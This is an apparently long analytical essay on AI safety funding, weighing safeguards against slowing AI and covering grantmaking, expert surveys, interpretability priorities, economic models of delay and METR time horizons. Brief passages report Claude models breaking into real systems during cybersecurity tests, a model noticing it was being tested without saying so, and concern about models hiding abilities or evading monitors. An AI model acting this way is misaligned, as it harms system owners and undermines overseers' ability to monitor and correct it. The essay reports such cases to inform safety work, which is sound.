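In *About me and Manifund*, Austin Chen, a co-founder of the grantmaking platform Manifund, expects spending on AI safety to grow even faster than spending on AI. He argues that the field lacks the financial infrastructure to give away billions. The field developed through grants, and somebody has to read, judge and follow up on each one.

Good organisations are also scarce. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to found new ones, and advertises "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Coefficient Giving is on course to commit over $1 billion in a year, and would hardly need to advertise for founders if enough were already applying. Money can train more researchers, but slowly, because newcomers need mentors and the best mentors would otherwise be doing the research themselves.

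Computing power is scarce mainly for people outside the big companies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. Anthropic's spending on safety compute, roughly estimated at $1.75 billion a year, would pay for 35,000 grants of the maximum size.

A company that wants more compute for safety has to take it from another use. Gan models a company that can take it from capability research, which delays stronger models, or from the chips that serve customers. In the simulations, taking it from customers, most of it early, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk was lower. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on how much Gan assumes safety research can achieve.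 Still, they suggest that companies needn't wait to learn which safety methods will work, because reserving chips before then had little downside unless the safety work also made models more capable.

Donors can't buy outside evaluators more access to AI companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, assesses Anthropic's reasoning using only the company's own report. Even with twice the budget, the reviewers would have had only that report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues expect better terms next time, since Anthropic has announced wider access for outside evaluators. But until a law guarantees access, evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate to grant it.

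### What 53 specialists would fund

The 2025 *Expert Survey* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ranks research topics in unusual detail. It lists 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. Fifty-three specialists each rated some of these areas on importance and on tractability, meaning how easily more work would bring progress.

Testing did best, with six of the top ten areas focused on evaluating dangerous capabilities such as hacking, deception and help with weapons. The specialists also thought highly of research on overseeing agents and on how new abilities emerge as models grow. Every area about groups of interacting AI agents reached the top 30.

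Several kinds of security scored high on importance but low on tractability. They include protecting model weights from theft, securing the supply chain, controlling who can access a system, and confidential computing, which shields data even while a chip is processing it. IAPS thinks these need larger and longer investments. For a funder with less than $10 million and two years, it recommends tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for scalable oversight, and ways to measure and monitor groups of agents.

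The exact ranks deserve little weight. If each specialist rated 20 areas (an invented number), each area got about ten ratings. Suppose ratings were on a five-point scale and typically fell about one point from the average. Two areas would then have to differ by almost 0.9 points before anyone could be fairly sure the gap wasn't chance. The difference between fifth place and twenty-fifth could easily be due to chance. The broad pattern is more believable because it holds across many related areas.

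Of the 53 specialists, 52 named at least one area as both important and tractable, which IAPS sees as a sign of optimism. But the result is weak evidence, because someone who rated 20 areas and had a one-in-six chance of judging each one important and tractable would have a 97% chance of naming at least one.

Ratings of importance and tractability also don't account for how much money an area already has. Companies and governments have strong reasons of their own to test for weapons and hacking abilities, so a donor's next dollar may do more in an area that specialists ranked lower and nobody funds. Testing also makes people safer only if somebody acts on the results, which IAPS didn't ask about.

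### Methods that developers do not use

According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's consensus document, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Sexual abuse images made with AI are the clearest example. Methods for preventing them are comparatively mature and include filters for training data and tools for detecting the images. But some commercial providers still have no effective protection against "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs.

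The document gives no count of preventable incidents, and deciding which incidents were preventable is hard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models reached the internet because somebody had misconfigured the test environment, which a routine check might have caught. But a well-behaved model would not have broken in even with internet access. Anthropic therefore blames both poor operational security and two flaws in the models, one of which is a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both flaws in earlier publications but had not managed to train them away. Existing methods could have prevented the damage, even with those flaws still in the models.

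Getting more developers to use an existing safeguard can prevent more incidents than improving it. Suppose a safeguard prevents half of a certain kind of incident where it is used, and the developers who use it would otherwise account for 40% of those incidents. It then prevents 20% of the total. Research that raised its success rate from 50% to 75% would increase that to 30%, while extending the original version to developers who account for 80% of the incidents would increase it to 40%.

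This calculation overstates the benefit of partial adoption against deliberate misuse. As with DNA screening, the last few careless providers matter more than all the careful ones. Voluntary promises are least likely to cover those few, so the case for enforcement is strongest for misuse.

The best use of new money depends on why a safeguard is missing. Nobody knows how to make sure that a model isn't hiding its abilities, and regulators can't require a method that doesn't exist, so that problem needs research. Nearly all developers test their models, but some do so much more rigorously than others, so testing needs standards. Where a company ignores an existing standard to save money, a regulator or court needs to enforce it. Standards and enforcement cost far less than frontier research, but they need political support and technically skilled officials.

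However, past incidents are a biased guide because they come from models that people could still correct afterwards. If the field spent all its money on preventing repeats, it would be well protected against earlier models but might have nothing ready for one that can evade its monitors.

### Eighteen months or full understanding

Anthropic's interpretability team recently faced this choice between early and late benefits. It used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

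Part of the reason is that a complete account has proved difficult. The need for something usable has also become more urgent, because investigators of recent incidents want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and a model's written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

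The team also had a tool that already worked. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and a second copy to rebuild the activity from the description. The more accurate the rebuilt version, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The training directly rewards accurate rebuilding but not truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other means. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

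Whether this was the right choice depends heavily on how soon dangerous models arrive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the long project takes six years and has a 20% chance of success, with a 25% chance that its results would still come in time. The short project has a 60% chance of success and a 90% chance of being in time. The overall chance is then 5% for the long project and 54% for the short one, so full understanding would have to be about 11 times as valuable as the short project's result to be the better bet. A slowdown in AI capabilities that raised the 25% to 50% would halve that required advantage, so the choice of which safeguards to fund depends partly on whether capabilities will be limited. People who expect a slowdown should fund more long projects than people who expect none.

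*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier. Two leading teams have thus moved in the same direction, but Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that jobs and funding already favour unambitious research. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that work on the mechanisms of models had probably been bad for the field overall, because it occupied people who could have done something more useful. He wished the practical attitude had come sooner but was glad some people had pursued ambitious theoretical work.

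Both can be right if different funders pay for different things. Anthropic has commercial reasons to build monitors for its own products, so a donor who copies its new priorities will probably fund work the company would have done anyway. Slow research that would help every competitor needs outside money more.

### What grantmakers disagree about

Far more money may be coming. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That projection covers all causes, but if a tenth of the money went to AI safety, it would still be more than twice what all foundations expected to commit in 2026.

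Some people think donors may already be getting careless. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, senses a return to 2022, when the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, let many individuals hand out its money. FTX collapsed that November. Young asks which grants did harm, leaving aside the fraud at FTX.

Waiting can also reduce how much a donation achieves. Suppose a donor's shares double in value in a year, but a dollar of safety work then achieves only 40% as much because stronger models have already arrived. Each dollar held back would achieve only as much as 80 cents spent today. Small grants are safer to make quickly than large ones. A wasted $50,000 does little damage, while a badly run organisation with $100 million can draw good staff away from better ones.

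Donors also disagree about how much to worry that their wealth depends on AI companies. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading developers are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited Claude's estimate of 10% and thought it was, if anything, too low. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the OpenAI Foundation and the companies' own employees are all heavily exposed to AI.

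Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That is a good argument if slow progress causes the crash, but not if share prices fall for another reason and capabilities keep growing. Chen's example is a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival. Safety groups would then lose their income while the danger remained, so it seems prudent for donors to sell some shares early and for groups to hold a year or two of reserves.

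The dependence also affects how far people can trust outside scrutiny. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to investigate, and Redwood gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Even modest public funding for testers would weaken that link.

The balance between technical work and policy is the hardest of these disputes to settle with numbers. Political money has grown quickly. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes how committees that back AI safety became a major funding force in the 2026 US elections, while Leading the Future, a rival that had started with more than $100 million, reported no new donations in its latest quarter. US charities may not pay for election campaigns, so that money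 has to come from individuals and other donors, but foundations can pay for policy research. For instance, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer.

The adoption problem strengthens the case for policy work, since more research won't make a careless company use what researchers have already found. But paying for outside testers or a reporting system is very different policy work from campaigning for a slowdown. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) initially disagreed about campaigning for a slowdown, but their positions moved much closer as they revised their statements.

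### A minimum programme

A safeguard counts as basic here if it works well enough to require today and an outsider can check whether a developer has it. Seven measures come close to meeting both conditions.

| Measure | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Agreed thresholds, and testers with access to the model |
| Attacks on all the safeguards together | Skilled attackers, or software that can replace them |
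| Tight permissions for agents and sealed test environments | Staff time and routine checks |
| Monitoring of agents, with logs and a way to stop them | Computing power and human reviewers |
| Retraining a copy of an open-weight model for harm before release | Computing power, and a rule on which results block release |
| Outside review of the developer's risk assessment | Access to internal records, and no company veto |
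| Reports of serious incidents to a shared body | A common format and a duty to report |

Some safeguard work takes months of engineering. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways past its own classifiers for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays rewards for finding them. It met the goal in October with an automated system, almost three months early. A smaller developer would probably need to buy or borrow such a system, and a donor could pay for a shared one.

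Monitoring has the largest running cost, if OpenAI's figure of about 20% extra compute is typical. Developers should pay for it themselves as part of the cost of running agents. Donors and governments would do more good by funding what no single company will provide, such as common thresholds, independent testers and the body that collects incident reports.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's contributors would add hardware that lets companies and countries prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing secrets. That hardware belongs on a research list for now, along with methods for safely running large groups of agents and work on models that can tell when they are being tested.

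## Why fund safeguards rather than slow AI down?

A donor can pay for most safeguards without a new law or treaty, while limits on AI require governments, or at least competing companies, to agree. One of seven common arguments for putting safeguards first is based on this difference. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts answered early versions of several of these arguments in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), and some of her replies are still convincing.

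### Limits are hard to win

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom Grace quotes, expected any attempt to slow AI research through regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses like technology, which creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought the attempt would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. That would hurt safety efforts, because safeguards work only if those researchers build them into their models.

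The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 is evidence that safeguards win political support more easily than limits do, because in it the Trump administration opposed limits but endorsed a good part of the safeguards agenda. The plan told agencies to remove rules that hold back AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend AI money. It also called for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA, and backed government tests of frontier models for national security risks. It said federally funded scientists should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

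The plan endorsed this research but set no budget for it, so agencies had to find the money in their existing budgets or ask Congress for more. In 2024, Congress allowed the US AI safety institute $10 million, about a hundredth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

Grace replies to pessimists like Byrnes that people slow down valuable technologies all the time. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have held back nuclear power and genetically modified food. Hardly anyone clones humans, even though no global treaty forced countries to agree. Commercial pressure is also weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

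Grace also doubts that calls for caution must alienate AI researchers, since many of them think AI could cause human extinction. People outside the AI safety community can campaign too. In 2022 she guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would be enough for a decent slowdown. Four of the most important leaders endorsed a slowdown in September 2026. They may not follow through, but Byrnes's fear of a lasting feud looks less plausible since their endorsement.

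Her examples give less reason to expect limits to come quickly. Opposition to nuclear power took many years to have much effect, and Amodei fears very dangerous AI within a year. The best precedent for a quick limit is probably the moratorium that researchers themselves organised in the 1970s on some genetic engineering experiments.

### Careful developers would fall behind

Grace summarises the blogger Scott Alexander as arguing that a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow it in the United States, so people elsewhere would decide how the technology turns out. By the same argument, criticising AI companies would discourage the most careful ones and leave AI development to the reckless ones.

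Grace answered with a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build advanced AI. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is some chance, *p*, that everything is destroyed and both sides lose ten units. Grace worked through the cases where *p* is 0, 50% and 100%. For any *p*, a side can expect these payoffs:

| | If the other side holds back | If the other side builds |
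|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

When *p* is below 45%, a side does better by building no matter what the other side does, which is an ordinary arms race. Above 90%, it does better by holding back no matter what the other side does. In between, it does better by copying the other side. At 50%, for example, if the other side builds, a side gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back, but if the other side holds back, it gets −1 by building and 0 by holding back.

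The payoffs are invented, and Grace notes that the loss from human extinction would be more than ten times the cost of building AI. If that loss were 100 units, the 45% threshold would fall to about 8%, while the 90% threshold would stay the same. So over a wide range of risks, both sides gain from a limit that binds them both, but a side that holds back alone loses. Each side most needs a way to check on the other.

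Alexander's concern is therefore a strong objection to one-sided limits but a weak one to mutual limits. He seems to agree, since in *Against SURA* (2026) he thinks a global pause offers the best chance of survival and objects to the idea that companies must stop even if their competitors carry on. Geoffrey Irving defends stopping alone under certain conditions in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026).

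The United States may also be far enough ahead to slow down a little by itself. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that it could slow down for about a month without losing its lead over China. A commenter pointed out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in October 2026, scored at a level on one capability index that an American model had first passed six months earlier. A six-month lead would easily cover a one-month delay, but the country can use up its lead only once, so this doesn't justify a long pause.

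In another of Grace's models, a side can even gain by giving up the race. Each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half the benefit of one side's safety work reaches the other. Grace assumed that the other side puts everything into capabilities, and that misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The best choice was still to put everything into safety. The rival then wins with a system that is halfway to full safety, which is better for the careful side than winning with an unsafe one. Grace doesn't trust the model much, but it shows that safeguards and slowness can go together, because the careful side falls behind when it puts its effort into safety research.

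### Progress could jump when a pause ends

During a pause, companies could keep buying chips and researchers could keep improving algorithms, and developers could use all of these gains at once when the pause ended. Sam Altman made this argument in a 2023 essay for OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where he preferred to reach advanced AI sooner partly because fewer unused chips would have accumulated. Carlsmith supports restraint but also worries about these "overhangs", since sudden progress could harm a society that has had no chance to adapt.

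If the number of available chips doubled each year, and better algorithms also doubled what each chip could do each year, developers could use 16 times as much effective computing power as soon as a two-year ban on larger training runs ended. Without the ban, they would have quadrupled it each year, and testers could have studied the models built in between.

But even a full jump only takes developers to where they would have been anyway. In this example, the world still gets two years without the stronger models in which to work on safeguards. It loses experience with the intermediate models. That loss matters a lot to people who think, like Amodei, that safety researchers learn most from the strongest models available, and less to those who want a pause long enough for a completely different approach.

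Regulators can also lift a limit in steps. If they let developers use four times as much effective computing power at first and 16 times as much six months later, testers would have half a year with the intermediate models. Limits on chip production would shrink the reserve further, but progress in algorithms would be harder to limit.

A related argument is that developers who can delay for only a limited time, for example because they have a six-month lead, may do best to save that delay until their models are almost dangerous and therefore most useful for safety research. Grace finds this plausible, but says that this and similar arguments for speed could basically all support either going faster or slowing down. Saving the delay also requires developers to recognise the right moment and then stop.

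### Delay costs lives and welfare

If AI could make people much richer and healthier, slowing it down would harm everyone who would have benefited sooner. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, examines when that benefit is worth a risk of extinction. The simplest version of the model is in a 2023 working paper by Jones. Each year of using advanced AI makes consumption grow by *g*, which Jones sets at 10%, and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as

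δ × *v* ≤ *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6. If δ is 1%, the risk costs 6% of a year's consumption while growth adds 10%, and society should go on. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra consumption less. When *v* reaches 10, society should stop.

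How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which economists write as γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, but if γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before and satisfaction has an upper limit.

| Risk aversion, γ (with δ = 1%) | Years of using AI | Consumption rises to | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
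| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If δ is 2%, society should stop immediately in all three cases, because 2% × 6 is 12%, more than the 10% gained from growth. The 1% and 2% are made up, as Jones says, and nobody knows the true figure well enough to say which is closer. The model therefore gives little support for confidence in either racing or stopping.

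Even infinite wealth hardly changes the results for people with a γ of 2 or more, because their satisfaction has a ceiling. Longer lives do change the results. A person who has 40 years left, and would have 80 if AI went well, could accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death without losing any life expectancy. Jones finds that if AI greatly reduces mortality, even quite risk-averse people can accept large existential risks. The model also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption benefits them more. A worldwide limit that suits rich countries might therefore be too strict for poor ones.

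Bostrom (2026) takes this reasoning furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will die of something and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Bostrom replying to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

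In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy even if the risk of catastrophe is as high as 97%. Someone might have 40 years left but stand to live another 1,400 if all went well. With a 97% chance of immediate death, the gamble would still raise their remaining life expectancy to 42 years. Hardly anyone would take it, and Bostrom doesn't intend the simplest model as a recommendation. The model ignores how the benefits are shared and counts a person's thousandth year of life as worth as much as their next year. His later models allow for such factors, and for progress in safety research, but he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

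Those later models are the most careful version of the argument against delay, but in many cases their best plan still includes a short pause. Developers would move quickly until they can build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work, and then wait briefly before fully deploying it. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his slogan for this, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

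The best reply is that the choice is usually about how long to wait for superintelligence, not whether to build it now or never. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay for more preparation would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. McAleese guessed that each year would lower the risk by one point, which is just above that threshold. A slightly lower guess would count against delay, but assuming more realistically that superintelligence would save fewer people in its first year would lower the threshold.

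Jones's simple model can't show whether funding safeguards is better than slowing AI down, because its yearly risk stays the same however long society prepares. Tom Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, lets society choose a pause. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, some pauses missing from the original results turned out to be optimal.

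Counting future generations would greatly strengthen the case for delay, since a year is a tiny part of a long future and extinction would end all of it. Bostrom deliberately considers only people already alive. He stresses, in an internet forum post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that anyone judging which timeline is best overall would have to consider other important factors too. Grace adds that specialised medical AI could bring some of the hoped-for health benefits while work on the most dangerous systems waits.

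### A stop might never be lifted

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a pause would probably become an AI winter, a long period in which investors lose interest. In this account only two basic forces drive AI progress, which are cheaper chips and rising investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. If a pause broke the momentum, only the slow improvement of chips would be left, and humanity might miss its best chance to develop superintelligence. wolajacy considers that a worse fate than a moderate risk of extinction.

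In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace finds it hard to understand the fear that a stop to AI development would last for an extremely long time, and she considers that risk low. She compares people who fear it to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, later generations will probably not forget about it.

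wolajacy's own account also implies a long delay rather than a permanent one. Suppose the investment boom has multiplied the computing power available for training by 100, and all of that disappears. If chips get twice as good for the same money every two years, they would make up the difference in about 13 years. That would be a heavy cost for people who hope AI will save their lives, but the technology would still arrive.

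Still, Grace's own examples should make her more worried about limits that outlast their purpose. The ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted about three decades. Nuclear power has never fully recovered in some countries. The people who would have benefited from these technologies mostly didn't know what they were missing, so they put little pressure on regulators. A limit on AI should therefore come with an expiry date or a clear condition for lifting it that developers can realistically meet.

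This fear is also hard to reconcile with the fear of a sudden jump when the pause ends. If investors lose interest during a pause, they will stop buying chips, and there will be no large stockpile to use afterward. If companies keep stockpiling chips because they expect to resume, an AI winter is unlikely. A critic of pauses can worry about both possibilities, but can't count the full harm of both against the same pause.

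### Resilience may work better than withholding capabilities

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt even new methods that already work. On this view, society will have time to adapt, and drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good.

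Narayanan and Kapoor are especially critical of "nonproliferation", which means keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few approved developers. Like Toner, they expect the controls to become more and more intrusive as it gets cheaper to build equally powerful models. The controls would also reduce competition and leave society dependent on a handful of companies, where a single failure could affect everyone. They would rather put the main defences where attacks land. Email providers, for example, can filter out fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

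This is a good argument against relying on secrecy or licences to keep a capability away from criminals for long. It is a weaker argument against slowing frontier AI development for everyone, because that would not necessarily give anyone a monopoly. A general slowdown would also give defenders more time, which open-source maintainers need to fix their backlog of flaws.

The argument also depends on AI remaining a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. An email filter protects people from a fraudster with a chatbot, but it does little against a system that its developer can no longer stop. Someone who thinks loss of control is a real possibility can agree with them about scams and cyberattacks and still want a limit on the most capable models.

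### Faster science could favour defence

Slowing AI might also slow the research that would make people safer. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) considers a similar problem in biology, where scientific progress makes people healthier and richer but may soon help terrorists engineer deadly viruses. If later discoveries end the dangerous period that would follow, which Clancy calls the "time of perils", faster science could reduce the total danger by shortening it. Clancy cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner with a similar result. In that model, richer societies spend more on safety, so fast growth can be worth its higher yearly risk if it makes a society rich enough to protect itself sooner.

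The idea comes down to a ratio, because the total risk is roughly proportional to

yearly risk ÷ speed of progress.

Suppose adequate defences would take 20 years to develop at today's speed, with a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk would be about 18%. If science went twice as fast and the yearly risk stayed at 1%, the defences would take ten years and the total risk would be about 10%. But if dangerous discoveries also came twice as fast and the yearly risk doubled, the total would again be about 18%. Faster science reduces the total risk only if the yearly risk rises by a smaller proportion than the speed does.

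That assumption is doubtful for AI. New capabilities are a large part of the danger, and they arrive faster when research speeds up, but much of the defence doesn't. A volunteer still needs time to review a patch, and a hospital still needs years to replace its computers. The yearly risk could then rise proportionally more than the speed of research, which would increase the total risk.

Clancy's results for biology depend mainly on whether civilisation is at stake. If it isn't, faster science is worthwhile as long as the new dangers raise the annual death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points, and Clancy thinks the best forecasts are well below that. The answer is much less clear if extinction is possible. Clancy estimates that specialists' forecasts of the annual extinction risk are 140 times as high as those of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.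 In one version of the model, speeding up science isn't worthwhile if the specialists are right and the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of today's welfare, though Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates.

Donors can avoid part of this dilemma by paying for defence directly. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann expected any separation of useful technologies from harmful ones to break down within about a decade, because their techniques are so closely related. Clancy replies that even a few years of separation could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world. That would be enough time to patch a lot of software and build many air filters, neither of which requires a stronger AI model.

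### Which limits the arguments rule out

Any limit that slows useful AI delays its benefits, however well governments design it. This objection is weaker against a short limit than a long one, and weakest against a limit that affects only the most dangerous systems. The argument for faster science also counts against any general slowdown, provided that each advance helps defence more than attack. Both arguments can be outweighed if having more time would reduce the risk enough.

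Limits on AI are hard to win, whether they are good or bad. This lowers the chance that political work will succeed but doesn't change whether a limit would help, so donors should discount such work for the risk of failure. That discount should be smaller now that several heads of AI companies have endorsed a slowdown.

The remaining four arguments are mostly about how a limit is designed. A limit that also binds competitors doesn't put careful developers at a disadvantage, and one that is lifted in steps needn't cause a sudden jump in capabilities. An expiry date or a clear condition for lifting the limit makes a permanent stop less likely. A limit that applies equally to everyone avoids much of what Narayanan and Kapoor dislike about nonproliferation.

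Getting all of these features at once is hard. Binding competitors in other countries may require a powerful international body, and Carlsmith worries that many kinds of international restraint would concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments. Grace thinks people worry too much about such details. She argues that the stakes of overregulating AI are tiny compared with those of underregulating it, and that a badly aimed rule will usually just slow things down. But a rule that slows only the careful developers could raise the risk, so her view is too relaxed.

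Carlsmith also argues that people who reject restraint altogether, but admit that humanity might need to slow AI down to survive, are planning to die in that situation. Someone can accept all seven arguments and spend most of a budget on safeguards while still funding the inspection methods and draft agreements that a limit on AI capabilities would need.

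## Can safeguards keep up if AI is not slowed?

More funding produces more safety research, but not always sooner. Some safeguards improved a lot in 2026, but the length of the tasks that AI models can complete grew about tenfold that year, and nobody has shown that safeguards are improving at a similar rate. The main hope of keeping up without a slowdown is that AI will do the safety research itself, but so far it helps most with the parts that are easy to check.

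### Work that money can't hurry

Many safety projects consist of steps that have to be done in order. To find out whether a new kind of training makes a model more honest, researchers train the model, test it, work out why it still lies and train it again. Suppose a project needs 12 months of such steps, plus 48 person-months of work that can be divided among people. A team of four would finish in 24 months and a team of 16 in 15 months, but the project would take at least 12 months however large its budget was.

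Some safeguard work also has to start again with each generation of models. For example, monitors that read a model's written reasoning work less well on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Institutions are even slower. Between May and November, open-source maintainers patched less than a sixth as many flaws as Anthropic reported to them.

Carlsmith's basic case for restraint is that making AI safe takes time. At each stage of development, people have to make sure the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity, and they fail if they run out of time at any stage. Carlsmith hopes that AI will do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but AI systems would also need time to do it.

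### A doubling every 3.6 months

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same ones. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the rate is 50%. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them much faster.

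The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks by November 2026. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's older estimate of seven months.

A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over a research project of *t* months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows about 100-fold (2^6.7) over a two-year project.

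| Doubling time | Growth in two years | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's older estimate) | 11 times | 290 hours |
| 4.0 months (10% slower than now) | 67 times | 1,800 hours |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 100 times | 2,700 hours |
| 3.2 months (10% faster than now) | 170 times | 4,600 hours |

A full-time worker would need about 16 months to do 2,700 hours of work. So a team that starts a two-year project on today's models might publish a method for supervising agents that do a few days' work, even though agents by then are doing more than a year's work.

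The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, however, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is only about four months of progress at the current pace, so even if the true horizons are lower, a two-year project would gain little time.

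Forecasts of a slowdown have not come true so far. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A 3.6-month doubling time is still tenfold growth a year. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this guess was much too low because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). November's 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

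A horizon 100 times as long doesn't make a model 100 times as dangerous, or even 100 times as capable. Another forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how many times better one is than another. For some dangerous abilities, a small rise in the score could matter more than all the earlier progress.

Ordinary work is also harder for AI models than METR's tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports the investor Ramez Naam's analysis of internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, models completed real tasks lasting about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times as high. If that gap stayed constant, real-world ability would trail the chart by about a year and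 a half but grow just as fast. But if the gap is widening, there is more time to develop safeguards than the chart suggests.

Measuring capabilities also takes time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. With 2,700-hour tasks, it would take 270,000 hours. Even with unlimited money, METR would have to wait about 16 months for the first person to finish, and at the current pace the length of tasks AI can complete would grow more than twentyfold in that time. METR already relies mostly on estimates of how long its new tasks would take people.

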